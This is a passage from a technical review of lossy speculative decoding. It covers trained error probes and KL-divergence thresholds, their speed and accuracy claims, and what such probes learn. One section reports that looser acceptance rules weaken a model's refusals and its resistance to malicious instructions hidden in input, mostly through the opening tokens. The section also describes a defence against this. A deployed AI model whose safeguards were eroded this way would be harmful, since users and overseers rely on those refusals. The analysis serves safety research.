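The probe also works with EAGLE-2. Adding the probe raised Llama-8B's speed from 89.8 to 102.6 tokens per second and lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 81.0%.

Yoon and colleagues compared SelfJudge with their own version of AutoJudge, using thresholds they had fixed in advance on separate data. The strict setting has the best recall and the loose one the best F1 score. (Flagging every token gives perfect recall, so the strict setting must also have had some other limit, which the paper doesn't state.)

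| Llama-1B / 8B | GSM8K: accepted length | GSM8K: accuracy | MMLU: accepted length | MMLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative decoding | 9.14 | 80.7% | 4.36 | 65.0% |
| AutoJudge, strict | 9.71 | 80.1% | 4.47 | 64.6% |
| AutoJudge, loose | 11.63 | 78.4% | 5.15 | 63.1% |
| SelfJudge, strict | 10.09 | 80.7% | 5.14 | 64.4% |
| SelfJudge, loose | 11.29 | 80.5% | 6.38 | 62.7% |

On MMLU, the loose AutoJudge and the strict SelfJudge accept almost the same number of tokens, but SelfJudge is 1.3 points more accurate. On GSM8K, the loose SelfJudge accepts slightly fewer tokens than the loose AutoJudge but is 2.1 points more accurate. SelfJudge therefore has the better trade-off on both tasks, although it was also trained on more varied data.

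Two teams report conflicting results for AutoJudge on LiveCodeBench. Garipov and colleagues report a loss of about two points while accepting more than 22 tokens per check. In Yoon and colleagues' version, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 8.6% to 0.7% at the strict setting and to 2.1% at the loose one. The strict setting should not do worse than the loose one, so something other than the threshold was probably wrong.

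The latest independent test, in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, is more favourable. With Qwen2.5-0.5B drafting for Qwen2.5-72B, AutoJudge had the best trade-off among three ways of letting the draft model influence the output. On MATH, it was more accurate than standard speculative decoding over a wide range of thresholds. But on some benchmarks accuracy rose and fell as the threshold changed, so a threshold that works on one task still needs checking on others.

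### Draft windows and inflated speedups

A long window helps only if most of its tokens pass. Ziashahabi and colleagues give a formula for the speedup over plain decoding. Let γ be the window, k the accepted length, and c the time for one draft token divided by the time for one pass of the target model:

speedup ≈ (k + 1) / (γc + 1)

Their draft model runs 3.94 times as fast as the target model, so c is about 0.25. With a window of 10 and 4.5 accepted tokens, the formula gives a speedup of 1.56 for standard speculative decoding, and they measured 1.57. At the loosest threshold, the formula and the measurement both give 2.46.

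A window of 10 is too long for the standard rule in this setup. If tokens pass independently, a window of 4 would raise the standard rule's speedup to about 1.84. The probe's speedup at a threshold of 0.5 would hardly change, because its best window is about 7 or 8. The probe would then be about 1.26 times as fast as standard speculative decoding, instead of 1.48 times.

Garipov and colleagues measured this effect directly by running standard speculative decoding with a window of 32 and again with the best window for each pair of models:

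| GSM8K, no worked examples in the prompt | AutoJudge's accuracy | Speedup over a 32-token window | Speedup over the best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B / 70B | 91.9% | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Llama-8B / 70B | 89.9% | 2.64 | 1.49 |
| Llama-1B / 8B | 80.2% | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Llama-1B / 8B | 77.4% | 1.72 | 1.17 |

For the larger pair of models, AutoJudge's speed is the same in both columns, while the baseline rises from 40.6 to 72.3 tokens per second. For the smaller pair, the team also shortened AutoJudge's window. With the original window, AutoJudge's 1.72-fold speedup amounted to 146.2 tokens per second, slightly less than the 147.7 that standard speculative decoding reaches with a window of 8 and no loss of accuracy.

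In its abstract, AutoJudge claims a speedup of about two times over speculative decoding, with an accuracy loss of at most 1%. That matches the first row of the table with the 32-token window. With the best window, the speedup at that accuracy is 11%.

Yoon and colleagues used the same window for every method, 20 tokens on GSM8K and 15 on MMLU, so their baseline is probably too slow as well. Their timing table also exaggerates the difference between SelfJudge and AutoJudge by comparing the loose version of SelfJudge with the strict version of AutoJudge. The accuracies it lists for MMLU come from a different task, summarizing news. SelfJudge lost 2.3 points of accuracy on MMLU, not the 0.7 that the table implies.

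Their speeds are also almost exactly proportional to the accepted lengths. On GSM8K, SelfJudge accepts 1.235 times as many tokens as the standard rule and runs 1.235 times as fast. The two ratios agree to within 0.02% in all eight of the paper's comparisons, which is closer than separate timings usually agree. The team may have timed only the standard method and calculated the other speeds from that timing and the accepted lengths.

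Bachmann et al. and Garipov et al. both measured speed with one response at a time. A busy server handles many responses at once, which leaves less spare computing power for checking drafts, so the gains there would probably be smaller.

### Measuring small losses of accuracy

Accuracy often falls by only one or two points, which a small test can't detect. In Garipov and colleagues' check on 132 GSM8K problems, changing the window alone shifted accuracy by 1.5 points.

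Because of this instability, the accuracies in their tables come from one program and the speeds from a faster one, which nobody has shown to be equally accurate.

A fair test runs the same problems with and without the probe, and counts how many answers go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Suppose 3% of all answers get worse and 1% get better, a net loss of two points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the standard error of that loss is about 0.55 points, so the loss would be clear. The standard error rises to 1.4 points on 200 problems, the number Ziashahabi and colleagues used for GSM8K and MBPP, and to 3.6 points on AIME24's 30 problems. The eight attempts they made per problem reduce the error from random sampling, but not the error from having so few problems.

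Testing only on easy tasks can miss a loss in accuracy. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a method without a trained probe lost 0.38 points on GSM8K and 6.67 on AIME. The loss can also vary by subject. With SelfJudge at a threshold of 0.5, Llama-70B scored 93.8% on GSM8K, slightly above the standard 93.0%, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 80.6% to 77.2%.

The same work identifies a subtler mistake in choosing the baseline. Some looser rules accept any token to which the target model gives a high enough probability, which also removes very unlikely tokens from the output. Removing those tokens improves the target model too, so comparing such a rule with an unmodified target model can make the rule seem harmless. The baseline should therefore remove the same unlikely tokens.

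Accepted length can't substitute for any of these tests. In *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026), an AutoJudge probe kept its accepted length on unfamiliar tasks while answer quality fell. The speedup that Ziashahabi and colleagues report also has to be read alongside accuracy. They report a speedup of up to 2.51 times "while maintaining the performance" of the target model, but they measured the 2.51 on AIME24 at the loosest threshold, where accuracy fell from 73% to 57%.

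### The lost guarantee and safety

A team that uses a probe, or a training-free rule such as that of Sun and colleagues, lacks the guarantee of standard speculative decoding and has only its own test results as evidence. Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million responses.

Bachmann and colleagues saw no unsafe draft tokens get past their probe, but they did not study this risk closely. Zhang and colleagues have since measured it for six looser acceptance rules, none of which uses a trained probe. They tested whether the models still refused harmful requests and ignored malicious instructions hidden in their input. With Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B, the looser rules kept on average 90.5% of the target model's lead over the draft model on mathematics and programming, but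 only 74.4% on the safety tests. Safety often began to decline when the rules accepted about 30% of draft tokens, while for several rules accuracy on ordinary tasks did not begin to decline until they accepted about 70%.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the damage to the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a response is a refusal. A trained probe could have the same weakness. AutoJudge's main training labels come from mathematics and programming, so they include no tokens that turn a refusal into compliance.

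Their remedy applies the standard rule at the start of each response and the looser rule afterwards. In their tests, this made attacks up to 92.4% less successful and kept 99.8% of the speed. Nobody has tried it with a trained probe, but that would need no new labels or training, since the algorithm would only have to ignore the probe for the opening tokens.

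## What the classifier has learned

A probe that does well on unseen tokens has learned something that tends to accompany errors, but this may not be the errors themselves. Four explanations are plausible:

- Recognition: the target model computes something different when a token is wrong, and the probe detects it.
- Disagreement: the probe detects that the draft and target models make very different predictions at that position.
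- Uncertainty: the probe detects that the target model is unsure of the next token, or that the whole problem is hard for it.
- Task cues: the probe has learned which types of token tend to matter in its training task, such as digits in mathematics.

If a probe detects only disagreement with a draft model, a formula could replace it and nobody would need labels. If it relies on task cues, each new kind of task will need new labels. Recognizing errors themselves matters most for warning users about mistakes in a model's own text, where there is no draft model to disagree with.

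### What self-correction shows

The main evidence for recognition is that Llama-405B often corrects a false statement it was forced to make. Besides the Berlin example, Bachmann and colleagues made it start an answer with the claim that a kilogram of stones is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. It then wrote "just kidding" and explained that they weigh the same. In two programming examples, the forced code contained a bug that the rest of the function could not repair. The model finished the function, pointed out the bug and offered a corrected version.

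These examples show that the model can detect the mistakes at some point, but not that a linear probe uses the same information. The probe has only the hidden state at the wrong token, while the model can attend to all the preceding text as it continues. In the programming examples, the model's output mentions the bug only after the function ends, so the model may not have computed anything about the bug until then.

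Because the forced statements are very unlikely as well as false, a probe that measured only how surprising a token is would also flag "Berlin". Draft models usually make more plausible mistakes, so a fair test would need false tokens to which the target model gives a reasonable probability.

For AutoJudge, self-correction is even a reason to expect the opposite score. Its search labels a wrong token as harmless if the target model later corrects it, as with the "32" in the pencil problem, and as critical if the model fails to recover. A probe that learned to detect upcoming corrections would have to accept the corrected tokens. Judge Decoding's labels fit the recognition argument better, because its annotators marked mistakes whether or not the model could recover from them.

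### Measuring disagreement

Sun and colleagues propose that AutoJudge's probe mostly measures disagreement between the two models. They quantify it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the target model's probabilities p with the draft model's probabilities q at one position:

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

KL is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It is large if the draft model gives a low probability to tokens that the target model considers likely. Suppose the target model gives "\*" a probability of 0.7 and "times" 0.3, while the draft model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With natural logarithms, KL is 0.18. If the target model gives "4" 0.98 and "2" 0.02, while the draft model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, KL is 1.09.

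The team divided AutoJudge's scores on GSM8K into ten equal ranges and calculated the average KL in each. The average rose with the score, whereas the entropy of either model showed no clear relation to it. These averages don't show the variation within each range, and the team gives no correlation for individual tokens, so many tokens could still have a high score and a low KL, or the reverse.

Their next method, JuDi, drops the probe and accepts a mismatch if KL is below a threshold. If the target model gives its first choice a probability above 0.9, JuDi uses only the standard rule. The table compares JuDi with AutoJudge on GSM8K, at settings with similar accuracy. Speeds are relative to standard speculative decoding.

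| Draft / target | AutoJudge: accuracy | AutoJudge: speed | KL threshold: accuracy | KL threshold: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B / 8B | 80.3% | 1.17 | 81.0% | 1.18 |
| Llama-1B / 8B | 78.4% | 1.27 | 79.5% | 1.33 |
| Llama-1B / 8B | 75.6% | 1.40 | 77.1% | 1.60 |
| Llama-8B / 70B | 92.1% | 1.28 | 91.9% | 1.24 |
| Llama-8B / 70B | 91.1% | 1.35 | 91.3% | 1.37 |
| Llama-8B / 70B | 90.0% | 1.45 | 90.3% | 1.45 |

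The KL threshold performs somewhat better than AutoJudge with the smaller pair of models and about equally well with the larger pair. In a separate test on 400 GSM8K problems, the threshold raised the smaller pair's accepted length from 10.6 to 17.4 tokens and lowered accuracy from 87.75% to 85.5%. With Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B, the accepted length rose from 6.9 to 19.2 tokens and accuracy fell by about two points. On LiveCodeBench, the threshold also performed about as well as AutoJudge.

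Averaging KL over a reasoning step worked less well than applying the threshold to each token. At an accepted length of about 13, averaging gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the per-token threshold. One token with a high KL can have little effect on a step's average, so a step containing an error may pass. Rejecting a step also discards all its harmless tokens.

### Disagreement and confidence overlap

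The rule for confident predictions had little effect in JuDi. It decided none of the cases at a KL threshold of 0.3 and only 4.9% at 0.8. Without it, accuracy at 0.8 was 84.4% instead of 83.1%, a difference of five problems out of 400.

A short calculation explains why the rule never mattered at 0.3. Suppose the target model gives its first choice a probability of at least 0.9, but the draft model prefers another token. The draft model can then give the target's choice at most 0.5, so KL must be at least

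0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

A threshold of 0.3 already rejects every such mismatch. A strict KL threshold therefore also tests the target model's confidence, so we can't attribute its success to disagreement alone.

KL can also be low when the draft model's token is wrong, and high when it is harmless. For example, if the target model gives "4" a probability of 0.51 and "2" 0.49, and the draft model has the reverse, KL is only 0.0008, so the threshold accepts "2" even if it is wrong. If the target model gives "hold" 0.9 and "contain" 0.1, and the draft model has the reverse, KL is 1.76, so the threshold rejects "contain", a harmless synonym.

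KL can't detect an error that both models would make with similar probabilities, either. Sun and colleagues reply that speculative decoding isn't meant to catch such errors, and that trained judges have the same limitation because their labels come only from mismatches. AutoJudge's labels do, but Bachmann and colleagues labelled complete answers, including some by Llama-405B, so their probe could in principle have learned to recognise errors that both models make. This would make little difference in speculative decoding, because the standard rule usually accepts those tokens anyway.

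### What the theorem establishes

Sun and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why AutoJudge and KL behave alike. It concerns logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let t(i) and d(i) be the target and draft models' logits for token i. The theorem uses the difference

Δ(i, j) = [t(i) − t(j)] − [d(i) − d(j)]

which shows how much more strongly the target model prefers token i to token j than the draft model does. The theorem has two parts:

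1. If the two models' logits are close, KL is approximately the sum of ¼ q(i) q(j) Δ(i, j)² over all pairs of tokens.
2. A linear classifier on both models' hidden states can be written as σ(Σ β(i, j) Δ(i, j) + b), with some set of weights β.

The second part is true of nearly any linear classifier. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so each Δ is too. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about 8 billion pairs, while the joined hidden states of Llama-1B and Llama-8B have only 6,144 numbers. With so many differences available, practically any linear classifier can be written as a weighted sum of them, including one with random weights or one that detects French. Similarly, any weighted sum of Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures can be written using their sum and their difference, even if Tuesday's weight is zero.

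The theorem also doesn't imply that the two scores rise together. Reversing the sign of every Δ leaves the approximation for KL unchanged, because it squares each Δ, but turns a high weighted sum in the classifier into a low one.

The approximation is also least accurate for large discrepancies, which are the ones the method is meant to detect. Sun and colleagues assume that the logits are close because the algorithm rejects large discrepancies, but it must first use KL to identify them. In the example with "hold" and "contain", the true KL is 1.76 and the approximation gives 0.87.

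Finally, the theorem and AutoJudge use different hidden states. KL compares the models' predictions before they process the draft token, while AutoJudge's probe uses the hidden states after they process it. AutoJudge's classifier can still be written in terms of Δ, but Δ then describes the models' disagreement about the token after the draft token. The proof also describes the training labels as depending on whether the models' top K tokens match, whereas AutoJudge's labels depend on the final answer.

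### Evidence that disagreement is not enough

The theorem doesn't settle the question, so the case for disagreement depends on the experiments, some of which count against it. AutoJudge's probe loses less than one point of AUC without the draft model's hidden states, and the other trained probes don't use them at all. Without those states, a probe can't calculate KL. It could still measure how low a probability the target model gave the draft token, which would be a rough substitute under greedy decoding.

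SelfJudge provides a second piece of evidence. Without the standard rule, its probe rejects many tokens on which the models agree, which a detector of disagreement should score as the safest. But the probe was trained only on tokens where the models disagree, so its scores for other tokens may mean little.

The choice of labels also seems to matter. Sun and colleagues paid about $10 to have Qwen3-Max, a large language model, mark the errors in 2,000 wrong answers that the draft model gave to GSM8K problems the target model had solved. A linear probe trained on these labels did worse than AutoJudge's probe at settings with little loss of accuracy. If linear probes could learn only disagreement, the source of the labels should matter less. However, the two training sets also differed in size and in which tokens they covered.

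### Is it general uncertainty?

Uncertainty about the next token explains AutoJudge's scores poorly. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between the scores and entropy. When they accepted tokens according to either model's entropy, accuracy fell much faster than with KL or AutoJudge.

Garipov and colleagues compared their probe's scores with the draft model's probability for the token it had chosen. Within single responses, the correlation varied between about −0.3 and 0.3. They report a covariance of −0.073 over the whole sample and conclude that the probe doesn't rely on the draft model's confidence.

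That conclusion depends on whether −0.073 is really a covariance. Values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a covariance of −0.073 would imply a correlation of at least 0.29 in size:

0.073 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

With more typical standard deviations of 0.3, the correlation would be −0.81. The team may have meant a correlation of −0.073, which would support their conclusion.

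Hidden states can also contain more information about errors than the model's token probabilities do. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the hidden state at the "exact answer" token, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On mathematics problems, the probe's AUC was 0.92 for Mistral-7B and 0.95 for Llama-3-8B. Using the lowest logit or probability among the answer's tokens instead gave AUCs of 0.71 and 0.89.

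Problem difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the same experiments, a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of its answer, reached an AUC of 0.72 on mathematics for both models. A probe can therefore do fairly well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this directly, using models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in a solution, hidden states added little to predictions that already used length, token confidence and question difficulty, but they still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question. The equivalent test for an error probe would compare critical and harmless tokens from the same problem. None of the four teams that trained probes for speculative decoding reports such a test.

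### A rule that flags mathematical symbols

Garipov and colleagues tested the simplest task cue for mathematics, a rule that rejects any mismatch containing a digit, an operator or a common variable and accepts the others. They also combined it with top-K acceptance. The table compares these rules with AutoJudge at the threshold that gives the closest accepted length, using Llama-1B and Llama-8B on GSM8K.

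| Rule | Rule: accepted length | Rule: accuracy | AutoJudge: accepted length | AutoJudge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 39.7 | 65.1% | 37.4 | 57.8% |
| Symbols and top 1,024 | 22.3 | 72.3% | 22.3 | 75.6% |
| Symbols and top 128 | 15.5 | 80.4% | 15.3 | 81.0% |

The paper concludes that the rules don't outperform AutoJudge, but in the first row, the symbols-only rule accepts more tokens and is 7 points more accurate. That setting loses too much accuracy to be useful, though, and AutoJudge is clearly better in the second row. At the strictest setting, they differ by only 0.6 points, less than the standard error of about 1.1 points for a single accuracy score on GSM8K's test problems.

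So most of AutoJudge's benefit at that setting could come from knowing that digits matter and that very unlikely tokens are risky. The hidden state after a token almost certainly contains both pieces of information. This doesn't prove that the probe uses them, since the two methods could reach the same accuracy while rejecting different tokens. The team doesn't report how often the methods agree.

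### Transfer to other tasks

Probes do worse on new tasks, as expected if they rely on task cues. The loss was moderate in Judge Decoding, where a probe trained without programming examples still preserved about 60% of the target model's lead over the draft model on HumanEval. The score fell by about six points, which is only about ten of the benchmark's 164 problems. Removing the programming examples also made the training set smaller, which could explain some of the drop.

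AutoJudge transfers less well. Garipov and colleagues trained one probe on GSM8K and another on LiveCodeBench, then tested each on the other benchmark. Each did significantly worse than the probe trained for that benchmark. Their explanation is that the GSM8K probe's training data probably contained no Python code, while the LiveCodeBench probe's data lacked the arithmetic and equations common in GSM8K.

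The GSM8K probe transferred poorly even to harder mathematics. On a set of hard problems from MATH, it mostly had a worse trade-off between accuracy and accepted length than top-K acceptance. The comparison covered a range of thresholds, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain this.

The probe beat top-K acceptance on GSM8K problems placed after 250 other questions, which made the prompts 8,000 to 10,000 tokens long. Garipov and colleagues present this as transfer from short to long prompts, but they also write that the training data came from the long version. If so, the experiment doesn't test transfer between lengths.

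Sun and colleagues tested a GSM8K-trained AutoJudge probe on the hardest problems in MATH-500 and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Its accuracy fell about as fast as that of top-K acceptance, and much faster than that of the KL threshold. On the mathematics problems, the KL threshold raised the accepted length from 13.9 to 32.0 for Llama-1B and 8B, with a loss of accuracy of less than one point, and from 13.2 to 26.7 for Llama-8B and 70B, with a loss of about 1.5 points. The MMLU-Pro result is less certain because the team used only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to five points.

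These results support KL as a practical method but weaken the claim that AutoJudge's probe has learned to measure it. If it had, the probe should have transferred about as well as KL did. The probe has learned either additional cues from GSM8K or an approximation to KL that works only on text similar to GSM8K.

### How far truthfulness probes generalise

Orgad and colleagues found similar limits in truthfulness probes. Across four models and ten datasets, the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the tasks needed different skills, the probes did no better than scores based on logits. The team concludes that models have several distinct representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

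Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found a limit even among factual statements. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got similar results. For example, on the sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, accuracy at the last layer was 64%, compared with 62% in the original.

They then questioned the training data, because many of the false sentences came from random substitutions, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject these for being implausible. They created false sentences that were plausible to the model, and left out facts that it seemed not to have learned. They also collected the model's answers to questions. The earlier findings held up only in part, and it remained difficult to transfer probes to text that the model had generated.

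The two papers are compatible. Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on the models' own answers and changed the task, whereas Servedio and colleagues also changed where the sentences came from. Both changes may occur at once if a team trains an error probe on reviewed answers to school questions and then uses it on a draft model's code.

A probe can even rank true and false statements backwards on new text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. These probes may have learned which words belong together, since "Paris is not in France" links the right names but is false. Probes from middle layers handled the negated statements well, which is another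 reason to prefer deeper layers. Testing only on ordinary statements would not have revealed the problem.

A common signal may exist even when probes transfer poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. An error probe trained on both mathematics and code might similarly learn a signal that works for both. It would still need testing on a third kind of task, because a probe can instead learn separate cues for each task in its training data.

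### Detecting errors with another model's hidden states

Two studies from 2026 test whether a model has special access to its own mistakes by comparing its hidden states with those of other models. A successful probe in speculative decoding can't show this, because the target model is checking another model's text.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states from the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over all the test questions, another model's hidden states generally predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own did. But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe trained on another model's hidden states could do well by predicting that other model's success.

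The team therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, the model's own hidden states now gave an advantage of about 5%, perhaps because each model stores different facts. For mathematics they still gave none. This suggests that mathematics probes depend largely on information available to any similar model, such as the difficulty of the question. But the experiment used hidden states from before the answer, so it doesn't cover mistakes made while working out the answer.

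Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, ran one model's response through a second model and trained classifiers on the second model's hidden states to find the first token of each false span. They report the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises the share of flagged tokens that are real errors at different levels of recall. A random classifier's PR-AUC equals the share of tokens that start a false span.

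With responses from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best PR-AUC from its own hidden states was 0.380. Those of Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, gave 0.471. Chance was 0.024. Because Gemma 2 is the more capable model, the team also tried the reverse, using SmolLM2 to find errors by the larger Mistral-7B:

| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
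| Neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

A BiLSTM processes the sequence in both directions, and a CRF is a final layer that makes the labels of neighbouring tokens consistent. SmolLM2's hidden states worked better than Mistral's own only with a CRF. Mistral's worked better with the first classifier, which is the most like an error probe. The test data contained 57 tokens that started a false span, and the team ran each experiment once, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

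The study shows that a probe can detect false spans far better than chance from another model's hidden states. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote the text "knew" it was making a mistake. The text itself may contain enough information to detect the error from the hidden states of any model that processes it.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows why ordinary validation can't settle the matter.

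*The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) examines a probe trained only on examples where the truth matched the answer the model was supposed to give. The probe could not distinguish the two, but it scored well on similar test examples, so those tests did not expose the problem. The remedy was to include examples in which the two differed.

For error probes, this means testing tokens on which the four explanations predict different verdicts:

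| Test token | Recognition | Disagreement | Uncertainty | Mathematical cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless synonym, where each model strongly prefers a different word | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| A wrong number that both models confidently prefer | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| "More" instead of "fewer", where both models are evenly split | reject | accept | reject | accept |
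| A correct number that both models confidently prefer | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| A harmless word, where both models are split between several synonyms | accept | accept | reject | accept |

Researchers could insert such tokens into existing responses and compare the probe's scores. Testing the second and fourth rows requires a probe trained on all tokens, as in Judge Decoding, because AutoJudge's training data contains only mismatches. A probe may well combine several kinds of information, so measuring the size of each effect would be more useful than picking a single explanation.

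Researchers could avoid new labelling by using the mismatches that AutoJudge has already labelled. They would first predict the labels from the KL divergence between the draft and target models, each model's entropy, the target model's probability for the draft token, and whether the token is a number or an operator. They would then add the hidden states and measure how much the AUC improved on unseen problems, and between tokens from the same problem. If it barely improved, the simple measurements could replace the probe. If it improved on GSM8K but not on LiveCodeBench, the extra information in the hidden states would probably be specific to school mathematics.

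Neither experiment would show whether the target model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers could take a correct token, shift its hidden state in the direction that raises the probe's error score, and let the model continue. If the model then "corrected" the token more often than after a random shift of the same size, the direction would play a part in self-correction. The probe would have to use a layer below the last one, so that later positions could draw on the change. A change to the last layer's hidden state affects only the prediction of the next token.
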